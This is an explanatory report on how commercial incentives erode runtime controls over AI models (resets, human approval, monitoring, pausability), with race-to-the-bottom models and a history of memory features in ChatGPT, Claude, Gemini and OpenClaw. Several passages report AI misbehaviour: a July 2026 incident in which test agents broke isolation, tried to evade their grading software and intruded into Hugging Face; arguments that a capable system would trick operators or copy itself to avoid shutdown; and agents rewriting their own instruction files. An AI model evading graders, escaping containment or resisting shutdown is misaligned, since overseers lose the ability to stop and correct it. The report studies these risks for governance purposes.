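# Commercial pressure to give up runtime control of AI models

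## What runtime control of an AI model is

Runtime control is the power to decide when a trained AI model runs and stops, what it remembers, what it may do and what records it leaves. The developer, which trains the model and usually hosts it on servers it owns or rents, has most of this power. A deployer, a business that builds a product on the model, has a smaller share, and the product's user has less still. Training shapes how a model tends to behave, and runtime control lets people act on that behaviour afterwards. This matters because no developer can yet tell from training alone how a model will act in every case.

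But customers often pay for products that weaken these powers. An assistant that remembers last month's work is more useful than one that starts fresh each day, and many buyers value an agent that finishes a job overnight more than one that waits for approval at every step. How much this demand weakens runtime control depends on the particular control and the burden it imposes, so it helps to start with how the controls work.

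### How a hosted model runs

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stored on servers. When a request arrives, software breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. The server then sends the reply back.

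In symbols, the reply y is a sample from p(y | x; θ), where θ stands for the weights and x for everything in the request. Nothing else enters. Answering does not change the weights, so yesterday's conversation has no effect on today's unless somebody's software saved it and put it into x. (Servers do hold some intermediate results for a while, which makes replies cheaper and faster but adds no information to them.)

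A chat feels continuous because software resends the whole conversation with each new message. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells customers to do this in its documentation for programmers. Customers can also include earlier "replies" that Claude never wrote, so whoever assembles the history controls what the model sees as its past. Resending is the default, but Anthropic also has a trial feature called message threads, in which its own server keeps the conversation and later requests carry only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. Products with long-term memory similarly retain information from conversations, but over months.

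Agents run on the same machinery. Software around the model reads its output, carries out any action the output specifies (a search, a payment, a command on a computer) and feeds the result back in as new text. A persistent agent works this way over long periods and carries stored memory from one session to the next. Each pass through this loop is a new request to the model, so someone could intervene at each one.

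### Four controls

A model is stateless when it keeps nothing from one request to the next, so every request starts from the same known state. The developer can reset the model by ending the request, which clears any confusion that has built up. The developer can also repeat a run. If a model gives a dangerous answer, an engineer can send the identical request a thousand times, count how often the fault appears, change one sentence and count again. The replies will vary because the software samples them, but the starting point stays the same. A persistent agent starts from whatever has accumulated in its memory, so repeating a run means restoring an old copy of that memory. It also means restoring the parts of the outside world that the agent has already altered, which is harder.

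Approval is a person's consent to a particular action before an agent carries it out. Requiring approval gives the person the power to refuse. This is possible because the model only produces text describing an action, such as a payment, which other software must then execute. How useful this power is depends on whether the person understands the request and has time to read it.

Monitoring means that people or other software inspect a model's inputs and outputs and an agent's actions. A blocking check must finish before the output or action goes through, so it can prevent harm, but it adds delay. After-the-fact review examines records once the action is over. It can't prevent harm from that action, but it can find patterns across thousands of requests that look harmless individually. It also requires keeping records, which some customers refuse to allow.

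Pausability is the practical ability to stop a model or agent and start it again with consequences its operator can accept. A single stateless request is easy to stop, but an agent halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system is harder to stop, because a half-finished move may be worse than either staying on the old system or completing the switch.

The scientific exchange on AI safety that Singapore hosted in May 2026 produced a current definition of interruptibility, a related and wider property. An agent is interruptible if its operators can safely pause it, redirect it, stop it or undo what it has done at any moment, and if the agent cannot interfere with the mechanisms they use. Under the accompanying guidance, developers should build the stopping mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop, with graduated steps from slowing the agent down, through pausing and isolating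 it, to shutting it down. Deployers should decide what level of anomaly triggers each step, and whoever controls the environment in which the agent acts should be able to reverse its effects. Interruptibility requires that actions can be undone, which pausability does not, but it leaves out pausability's condition on cost.

### The argument from leverage

Overseers may still be able to control a model that is better than they are at a task, even if they could not have produced its output and cannot fully check it. They only need to notice that something went wrong. They can then stop the run, change the instructions or the model, and try again from a state they choose. They also learn from the failure, which a stateless model does not remember on the next attempt.

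Even a poor check can help when a model attempts many harmful actions. If the check catches each harmful action with probability q, and the model makes n independent attempts, the chance that the check misses all of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. A check that catches only one harmful action in five will miss all ten of ten attempts about 11% of the time. One catch is enough for people to halt the system and look for the fault. But the same check misses the first attempt 80% of the time, so it helps with errors that people can survive and correct, but offers little protection against a single irreversible one.

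This also depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. An agent with memory may record which attempts failed, in which case q falls with each try. Making the agent stateless removes that problem but leaves others. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so all of them can exploit the same blind spot in the check at once. Current models can also often recognise when they are being tested, so a long record of good behaviour may come from conditions unlike the ones that matter.

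If leverage depends on short runs and clean starts, perhaps useful AI could be built almost entirely from systems that run briefly and start fresh. Eric Drexler made the fullest case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He started from what AI systems actually did, which he described at the EA Global conference in 2018 as performing tasks for somebody within limits of time and resources. Other writers on the subject had mostly imagined a highly capable AI as a single mind with its own goals. Drexler proposed that AI could reach any level of ability as a collection of services that perform such tasks, including the task of developing new services. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) illustrates the idea with three services: one models the world, one plans, and one decides. Together they can be very competent, although each has limited resources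 and a short-term goal.

The scheme's safety depends on the claim that a system with an open-ended goal for the indefinite future has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because those help with nearly any such goal, while a task that ends within the hour gives it no such reason. Drexler adds that a system of any level of intelligence could be given such a task. He relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Drexler's usual example is translation, which takes wide knowledge of the world to do well but ends when the text is done. He also separates learning from use, so that developers pool experience and train improved systems on it, while the deployed system need not learn at all.

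Drexler accepted that persistent agents were possible, but argued that they were optional and offered little that services could not. He expected people to want systems that plan and act in the world. He thought that in markets and in war, the advantage of faster reactions can push people to hand tactical control to AI, but that strategic decisions leave time for human judgement and so create little pressure to give up control. This distinction seems weaker when an agent makes thousands of small purchasing or coding decisions overnight, because together they may determine a firm's strategy without anyone having chosen it. A simpler objection to his argument about value is that an owner may want an agent that is told to earn money without further supervision, even if it adds nothing to the economy that services would not.

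One general-purpose model now underlies many different services, so Drexler's limits on each service would have to sit mostly in the software around the model, in what that software sends, what it stores and which tools it connects. Keeping a service bounded has become largely a matter of runtime control. Even if every service is bounded, the system they form together may not be. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes up Drexler's model and argues that general capability might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. It notes that performance and scale are the main reasons multi-agent systems are developed, and that accountability in a large network is hard to trace. Switching off one service may leave the rest of the network running.

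### The objection from capability

An older worry is that runtime control fails against a system capable enough to work around it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that if a system's software prevents it from modifying its own code, and the payoff is great enough, the system will be motivated to break that protection. If it cannot do so through software, he argued, it will try to persuade or trick a human operator. He concluded that outside constraints on self-improvement eventually lead to "an arms race of measures and countermeasures". His example was self-modification, but the reasoning extends to an off switch, since a system that has been stopped achieves nothing further.

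According to a review in The Spectator of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that a machine that had to trick or bribe people would be vulnerable, because people could still shut it down. But they argue that it might copy itself everywhere, so that people no longer could. The essay *The Problem* quotes Anthropic as associating the fourth of its AI safety levels with systems able to avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely.

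A reply in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven and says it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is (getting a model to have the aims its makers intend), whether a misaligned system would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Runtime control matters most to the third question, because it may let people find and fix faults in earlier systems even if it would fail against some future one. A hosted model also can't escape by copying itself unless its weights leave the developer's servers, which is a security problem with its own defences. The leverage argument and Omohundro's objection differ on whether a system has aims that outlast its task, and nobody can yet determine that with confidence by examining a model. The Singapore guidance covers agents that are compromised, misused or faulty, but it also leaves aside the hardest case,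 in which an agent works exactly as engineered in pursuit of the wrong goal.

An incident in July 2026 offers some support to both sides. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) recounts how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, reached the open internet and began trying to evade the software that graded them. About 700 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI held the servers and could stop every run, but this did not help until someone noticed the intrusion. However, the intrusion was stopped, and investigators could later study the agents'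 messages. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring software. This is quite different from resisting shutdown, so the incident shows a failure of containment but leaves Omohundro's prediction largely untested.

### Means, authority and cost

People who ask whether someone can switch an AI system off may be asking whether a working mechanism exists, whether anyone has the right to use it, or whether anyone can afford to use it. The phrase "kill switch" doesn't distinguish these questions. Perez separates the first two by describing a switch as a technical object and stopping as a legal and institutional practice, which requires deciding who may act, based on what evidence and whose knowledge.

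The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026, which Perez also describes, had problems on all three counts. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company could stop the models but could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It disputed the basis of the order but accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. Customers uninvolved in the dispute lost access until Anthropic restored it in stages, finishing on 1 July.

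Perez tried to measure what is usually missing when an AI system is not stopped. He had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm under a fixed protocol, and they found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Reported incidents are not a random sample, and the coders were AI models. The larger limitation for this report is that Perez sorts what was missing into legal authority and technical capacity, so the figures don't show how often a company had both but judged the stop too expensive.

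Commercial pressure mostly acts by raising the amount of evidence an operator needs before stopping a model. Let C be the cost of a stop, H the harm it would avert and p the probability that the alarm is genuine. Stopping is worthwhile when pH exceeds C, or p exceeds C/H. Suppose the harm would be $100 million and a stop costs $1 million. A suspicion of just over 1% then justifies stopping. If customers build payrolls and hospital rotas on the model until a stop costs $20 million, the same rule means the operator should wait until the suspicion passes 20%. The switch still works and the operator still has the right to use it, but the probability needed to justify a stop is twenty times higher. If an agent's errors compound, the harm may occur while the operator is gathering the extra evidence.

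Money also affects the means and the right to stop a model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the means of stopping other people's copies, and a contract that promises continuous service may narrow the right to interrupt it. A rival that skips a slow check can sell a faster product, so approval and monitoring, like pausing, can cost a developer sales. Laws that require an off switch deal mainly with the means, and an operator who complies may still find the switch too expensive to use.

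## Why competing developers drop costly controls

Every control on a running model has a cost per task, c, which includes computing power or staff time and the business lost because the product is slower or less convenient. Let p be the amount by which the control reduces the probability of harm on one task, and H the size of that harm. Whether the developer keeps the control also depends on s, the share of the harm that the developer itself would bear through damages, fines and lost reputation, and r, the extra amount per task that customers pay for a product with the control.

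A developer that cares only about profit keeps the control if

c ≤ s·p·H + r

while society gains from the control whenever

c ≤ p·H + r.

In the second line, r should cover only benefits to customers, such as easier audits, that go beyond the harm they avoid, because the sum already counts that harm. A control whose cost falls between the two limits is worth having but unprofitable to keep.

A check can be worth far more to society than to the developer that pays for it. In an invented example, a check costs 2 cents per task and removes a one-in-a-billion chance of a $1 billion harm, so it is worth $1 per task to society, fifty times its cost. If the developer would bear 1% of the harm and customers pay nothing extra, the check is worth only 1 cent per task to the developer, so the developer drops it. Over a billion tasks, the developer saves $20 million, but dropping the check leads on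 average to one additional $1 billion harm, of which the developer pays $10 million. If customers would pay 1.5 cents per task for the check, it would be worth 2.5 cents to the developer, who would keep it. A law that made the developer bear at least 2% of the harm would have the same effect.

### What sets the developer's share

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons to expect s, the share of the harm a company bears, to be small for AI companies. Many harms fall on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that courts could not easily assign them to one company. And a company can't lose more than it has. If its assets are W and the total harm is H, then s can be at most W/H, so a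 company worth $100 billion would bear no more than 1% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Once H exceeds W, the company has no more financial reason to prevent a catastrophe ten times worse.

The same paper suggests that r may be low because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't adjust what they pay for it. However, some buyers do ask for particular controls in their contracts.

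*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a "priced liability wedge", a quantity close to s. In its model, as this wedge approaches zero, firms cut spending on verification towards the lowest feasible level and deploy agents that nobody monitors. It also notes that better-behaved models give firms less reason to check them. This could be a problem if firms also give those models larger jobs, because H then grows as p falls, and the developer may notice only the fall in p.

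Competition can also push businesses to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such errors, so an agency that reduces them can compete better on price. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't capture everything its customers gain. The paper covers lower-impact errors rather than catastrophes, and safety training rather than runtime checks, but the incentive should carry over. Competition is most likely to weaken controls against harms that fall on somebody other than the business choosing the controls.

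### A model of the race

In the rule above, rivals matter mainly because they raise the cost c of a slow check. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a more extreme contest, in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins outright and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

Each of n teams has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution z between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). (These are c and s in the paper.) A team's score is x − z, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability z and causes a disaster with probability 1 − z. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, ability usually decides the race, so a team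 gains little by cutting precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same z, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth z·e to the team, so the cut gains it εze/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

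z = µ/(en)

or full precaution if µ is at least en. Below that point, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). It rises with the number of teams, because a team that is unlikely to win at its current level of precaution has little to lose by lowering it.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take fewer precautions than stronger ones. A team with capability x takes precaution z = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everything, the leader's precaution depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and equals Δ/e, also up to 1. If the leader took more precaution than that, it would be worthwhile for the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake.

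With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Of the three conditions in this model, the safest is always the one in which teams know no one's capability, including their own. When enmity and µ are both low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can also reduce it. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

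Under the decision rule, developers drop worthwhile controls because they bear too little of the harm. The race model adds that teams cut precautions even when the winner would lose everything in a disaster, because losing the race also hurts them. Higher liability might therefore not be enough to protect a control if a developer expected to fail commercially by keeping it.

However, the model doesn't exactly fit companies that sell AI services. The second-best product still earns money, the competition has no fixed end, and customers can reward precaution, which nobody does in the model. The closest parallel is probably a market in which several AI models are about equally capable. There, speed and freedom from interruption may determine which one customers buy, much as risk-taking determines who wins the race when µ is low.

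Newer models of competition leave more room for restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a rising safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Equally advanced firms both pause if they are slightly above the threshold, but race if they are far above it. Faster progress on safety, a greater hazard and more patience all favour pausing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Fudenberg and Koh with finding that, in this kind of game, restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier finding about ignorance, possibly because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, while firms that keep choosing can hold back on condition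 that the other does, which is easier when each can see the other's capabilities.

There is little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. An Unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but it raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The researchers capped that chance at 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups. The data did not support their advance predictions that players would choose more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, or that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

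The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker. It was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have made safer choices without one. It offers some support for the "ratchet" that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others.

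### Why agents might outcompete tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that competition discourages human approval in particular. He calls an AI a tool if it works out an answer and leaves people to act on it, and an agent if it acts by itself. A tool, in effect, needs human approval for every action. Branwen was responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky believed that even very capable AI could work like this, because programmers can separate the step that calculates an action from the step that carries it out.

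Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a principle of computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If human review takes a fraction f of the total time, no improvement in the AI can make the whole process more than 1/f times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, so speeding up the rest can at most double the program's overall speed.

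The same thing could happen in an office. Suppose an agent takes 54 minutes to do a job and a person takes 6 minutes to approve it, so approval accounts for 10% of the time. A new model does the job in 3 minutes. Approval now takes two-thirds of the time, and a firm that drops it can triple its output. The approver works as before, but c has risen because the firm gives up more work by waiting. Every improvement in the model can therefore raise c, even if nobody's attitude to safety changes.

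He also argues that the human contribution shrinks. In "advanced chess", played with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the machine's suggestions. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes. Overseers who rarely decide anything lose their skill, so p falls while c rises. But overseeing a model can be much easier than improving on a chess program's moves, because an approver may only need to recognise and refuse a harmful action.

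Customers' wishes matter too. Gwern says that people want to arrive without driving, rather than be given good directions. The legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly note in *Regulating AI Agents* that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main selling point of agents, their autonomy.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose what data to learn from, how long to think and what to try next should learn more than one that passively receives examples. The Go-playing program AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, and became superhuman only after it played against itself. Gwern reasons that, given enough data, an agent can do at least as well as any tool because it can always choose not to act.

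This second argument seems less relevant to runtime control, because most of the choices Gwern lists happen during training or within a single computation. A developer can train a model through trial and error and still require approval before it sends a payment. The threat to approval therefore comes from economic pressure. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare but very bad outcomes, and worries about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he adds that "the pressure will always be there".

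### Why other industries have not raced to the bottom

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, haven't competed away their safety testing. The question bears directly on Gwern's essay, which the paper doesn't discuss. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive for the companies responsible. Competition still pushes companies towards the least safety they can get away with, but these forces raise that minimum. In the decision rule, they raise s and r.

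They also set out when a company will keep up its precautions if it can't be sure that a rival will do the same. Let t be its confidence that the rival will, and let A be its payoff if both do. Let B be its payoff if it alone keeps precautions, C if it alone drops them, and D if both drop them. It should keep its precautions if

tA + (1 − t)B > tC + (1 − t)D.

Take A = 10, B = 0, C = 9 and D = 4, which are invented values. The company would need to be more than 80% confident that its rival will keep its precautions before keeping its own. Suppose a regulator then imposes a penalty worth 2 on any company that drops its precautions, so that C becomes 7 and D becomes 2. The required confidence falls to 40%. A modest penalty therefore discourages each company directly and also gives it more reason to trust the other. But if dropping precautions has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, trust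 will not help, and the companies need to change the payoffs, perhaps through common rules.

Askell and colleagues intended this as an analysis of pessimistic cases. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge research suggesting that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. They also treat companies as purely profit-seeking, though they don't believe this, and treat precaution as all or nothing. In reality, a company may cut safety without realising it, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has. But real companies interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round.

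So Askell and colleagues disagree with Gwern largely about how strong the opposing forces are. They themselves thought these forces were weaker for AI than for older industries, and there was little AI-specific law in 2019. The European Union's AI Act has since entered into force, but its duties for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The drug industry shows that a race to the bottom can be avoided, although doing so took strong institutions.

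### Why a dropped control is hard to restore

Customers build products that rely on a control's absence. A firm whose agents work overnight without approval has no night staff to approve anything, and a firm whose software needs an answer in half a second may have promised that speed to its own customers. If the developer brings the control back, it pays c again and also loses money while customers adapt or leave. If this extra cost per task is m, the developer will keep an existing control if c is no more than s·p·H + r, but will restore a dropped one only if c + m is no more than that amount.

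In the earlier example, the developer dropped a 2-cent check because it was worth only 1 cent to the company. If new evidence showed that the check would prevent three times as much harm as first estimated, it would be worth 3 cents, and a developer that still had it would keep it. But if restoring the check cost another 2 cents per task in engineering help, refunds and lost accounts, a developer that had dropped it would leave it off until the danger proved to be at least four times the original estimate. Two developers with the same evidence and costs could thus behave differently only because one dropped the check earlier.

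People also lose the ability to operate the control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI erodes the mental skills that oversight requires, and that current agent designs make this worse. Theirs is a position paper, not an experiment, but Gwern raises a similar concern about deskilled overseers. A company that restores approval after two years may find that its reviewers approve nearly everything because they no longer know the work well enough to object, in which case it bears the full c for a smaller p.

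A developer that drops a control can also lose the evidence for bringing it back. A blocking check produces a record of what it blocked. Without that record, the developer may not learn how much harm the check was preventing until a serious incident occurs.

The first developer to restore a slow check may lose customers to rivals that haven't. However, a customer that has built its business around one model can't leave quickly, which gives the developer some room to tighten its terms. But customers who can't easily leave are also worth more to win, so developers have a stronger reason to drop controls while they compete for new ones.

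### What the theory predicts

Nobody can directly observe most of the quantities in the decision rule, and it's easy to choose values afterwards that explain whatever a developer did. Predictions about which controls disappear, and when, are easier to test.

If the theory is right, developers should first weaken the controls that add delay or labour to every task and mainly protect people other than the customer. Checks that run in the background with little delay or labour should last longer, as should controls that protect the paying customer. It would count against the theory if developers had kept slow or labour-intensive checks for years, with little liability and no reward from customers, while losing business to close rivals that didn't have them.

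However, developers also have good reason to drop a check that prevents very little, or to replace it with a cheaper one that works equally well, so a weakened control doesn't by itself confirm the theory. Commercial pressure is a better explanation when p was substantial and the developer didn't replace the control with anything comparable.

If rivalry leads developers to loosen controls, they should do so soon after a rival launches a competitive product, and those with a narrow lead should do so more than those far ahead. Competition can change a developer's terms quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that Anthropic had planned to remove its best model, Fable 5, from its subscriptions and sell it only by usage. In July 2026 it announced that the $100 and $200 monthly plans would keep the model, with limits, though the $20 plan still excluded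 it. Willison attributes the reversal mainly to OpenAI's rival model GPT-5.6 Sol. But the original plan came from a shortage of computing capacity, not from concern about safety, so the episode doesn't show that commercial pressure removes safety controls.

Buyers who pay for controls that protect themselves would fit the decision rule, because their payments raise r, but they would be evidence against the stronger claim that competition steadily removes controls. Buyers who paid extra for controls that protect only strangers would be harder to explain if developers and customers act mainly from self-interest.

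The theory also implies that developers need stronger evidence of danger to restore a control than to keep one. If a developer dropped a costly control, restored it a year later on modest evidence and lost few customers, then m was small, and customers are more forgiving than assumed here.

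## From stateless models to agents that remember

Models are stateless by default, so keeping them that way costs a developer almost nothing to run. The cost c of statelessness in the decision rule is therefore almost entirely lost business from customers who would rather use an assistant that remembers them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all built memory into their products. How much control they gave up depends on how the memory works.

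### How software gives a model a memory

Whatever a model "remembers" is text that software stores outside the model and adds to a later prompt. ChatGPT's first memory feature did little more than this. Willison's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes a tool called "bio" that OpenAI gave the model. When the model sent a message to this tool, software saved the message as a note and included it in the prompts of later conversations. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a birthday card showing a jellyfish in a party hat.

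These notes missed a lot, because the model usually saved something only when the user gave a strong hint. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads a user's past conversations and records what seems useful. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes the version released in June 2026, explains that the process also revises old entries. For example, when a user's trip to Singapore ends, the process changes the note about it from an upcoming trip to a past one.

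An agent can include a short summary of its memory in every prompt, but it needs to search a large store. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, uses both methods. It keeps its memory in ordinary text files. At the start of a session, software loads the user's preferences, a file of long-term facts and the notes from today and yesterday. Older notes stay on disk until the agent searches for them. The search looks for matching words and similar meanings. To compare meanings, a separate model converts each note into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the software picks the notes closest to the query.

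In symbols, let M be the memory store before a request and x the user's new text. Software selects the relevant part of the store, R(M, x), and the reply y is a sample from p(y | x, R(M, x); θ). Afterwards the software updates the store:

M′ = U(M, x, y)

An engineer who wants to repeat a faulty run needs a copy of M from the time of that run. Running the earlier conversations again would probably not recreate M, because the replies would vary and a model often selects what to save.

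New America's *AI Agents and Memory* lists two components of a persistent agent besides its notes: credentials that let it log in to outside services, and a lasting profile tied to the user. Agents also have scheduled tasks, which start a run without anyone sending a request. An earlier set of OpenClaw instructions describes a "heartbeat" that woke the agent every 30 minutes by default. Under OpenClaw's newer *AGENTS.md template*, the agent checks for things like urgent email and approaching appointments two to four times a day.

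The same template instructs the agent to record its mistakes so that it doesn't repeat them, and to write lessons into the instruction file itself. This makes the agent more useful, but it also lets the agent partly write the rules it will start from next time. A record of failed attempts also weakens the argument from leverage.

### What a reset now involves

Ending a request used to reset everything. Each addition leaves something that survives the end of the request, though people can still remove it.

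| Addition | What a full reset must also clear | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notes saved during a chat | The notes and the original chat | Read, correct and delete them |
| Summary written in the background | The summary and the sources that could recreate it | Correct it or switch it off |
| Search over old chats and files | The chats, files and linked accounts | Delete them or start a chat without memory |
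| Credentials | Access to each outside service | Revoke the login |
| Scheduled tasks | Every future run | Cancel the tasks |

Deleting a remembered fact can be laborious. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact came up and any file that contains it, and disconnect any linked app that holds it. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats, so ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. OpenAI also acknowledges that the memory summary users can read may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

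Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes both Claude's old memory system and its replacement. Deleting a conversation used to remove it from Claude's memory as well, but now the memories remain until the user deletes them separately. Memories are also easier to inspect, because Claude's settings now list everything it remembers by topic. A user can still erase the whole store with one command.

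Where an agent's memory is stored determines who can reset it. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the memories of their chat products on their own servers. OpenClaw's files sit in the user's workspace, so the developer of the underlying model can refuse requests but can't clear the agent's memory. The files can also outlast the model. OpenClaw can import memory files from rival agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so a false note written by one company's model can cause errors in another's, even after the user has replaced the first model.

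Resetting also becomes more disruptive over time. Unlike clearing a stateless request, clearing two years of memory destroys something the customer relies on. If the owner of a business account turns off Claude's memory for the organisation, Anthropic immediately and permanently deletes every member's memories. An owner who suspects a problem in one person's memory can't edit it, and may well decide that the suspicion doesn't justify deleting everyone's.

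### How memory spread

OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024, launched it that April and extended it to free users on 5 September. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations, and free users got a lighter version on 3 June. OpenAI released the June 2026 system in the same order, first to subscribers in the United States and then to free users over the following weeks.

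Anthropic started later but moved faster. In August 2025 Claude could look up past chats when asked. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025) reported that a month later it could remember them without prompting. According to Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams*, this feature launched for business customers on 11 September 2025 and was extended to individual subscribers on 23 October. Free users got memory on 2 March 2026. By late August, Claude's chat product shared one memory with Cowork, which carries out office tasks, so an agent starting a job could use what the user had told the chatbot months before.

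Google connected memory to the data it already held. Its Personal Intelligence feature lets the Gemini assistant draw on services such as Gmail and Photos. In March 2026 Google made the feature free for all users in the United States, according to its *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026). In May it announced Gemini Spark, an agent that works around the clock. Spark went first to AI Ultra subscribers, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026). By 29 July Google was preparing to offer it to AI Pro subscribers in Australia.

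The early dates don't fit well with the prediction that developers loosen controls soon after a rival's launch. Claude got its first form of memory sixteen months after ChatGPT did, and free Claude users waited almost eighteen months longer than free ChatGPT users. Anthropic's decision in March 2026 to give free users memory is better evidence for the prediction. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) linked it to a surge of new users whom Anthropic wanted to keep, and noted that ChatGPT already offered memory free.

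Tools for importing a rival's memories also arrived close together. Anthropic promoted an easier version of its tool on 2 March 2026, and Google released one for Gemini on 26 March, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026). *Google Gemini joins the memory portability arms race* (2026) reports that Google had been testing the feature since February, before Anthropic's March launch. Google might have been responding to the experimental import that Anthropic had offered since September 2025, or both companies might have seen the same opportunity to take customers from ChatGPT.

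Spark looks more like a direct answer to a competitor. Gizmodo's *Google comes for OpenClaw with Gemini Spark, a personal AI agent* credits OpenClaw with starting the trend for personal agents and presents Spark as a large company's version. But Spark runs on Google's machines, so Google can stop or change it centrally. In this case, competition brought persistent agents to more people, but in a form that leaves the developer more control than OpenClaw does.

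Cost mattered as well as competition. OpenAI says it extended memory to free users in 2026 because it had cut the computing needed to serve them roughly fivefold. A company that had always wanted to offer memory would have launched it at about the same time even without a competitor.

### Why memory sells

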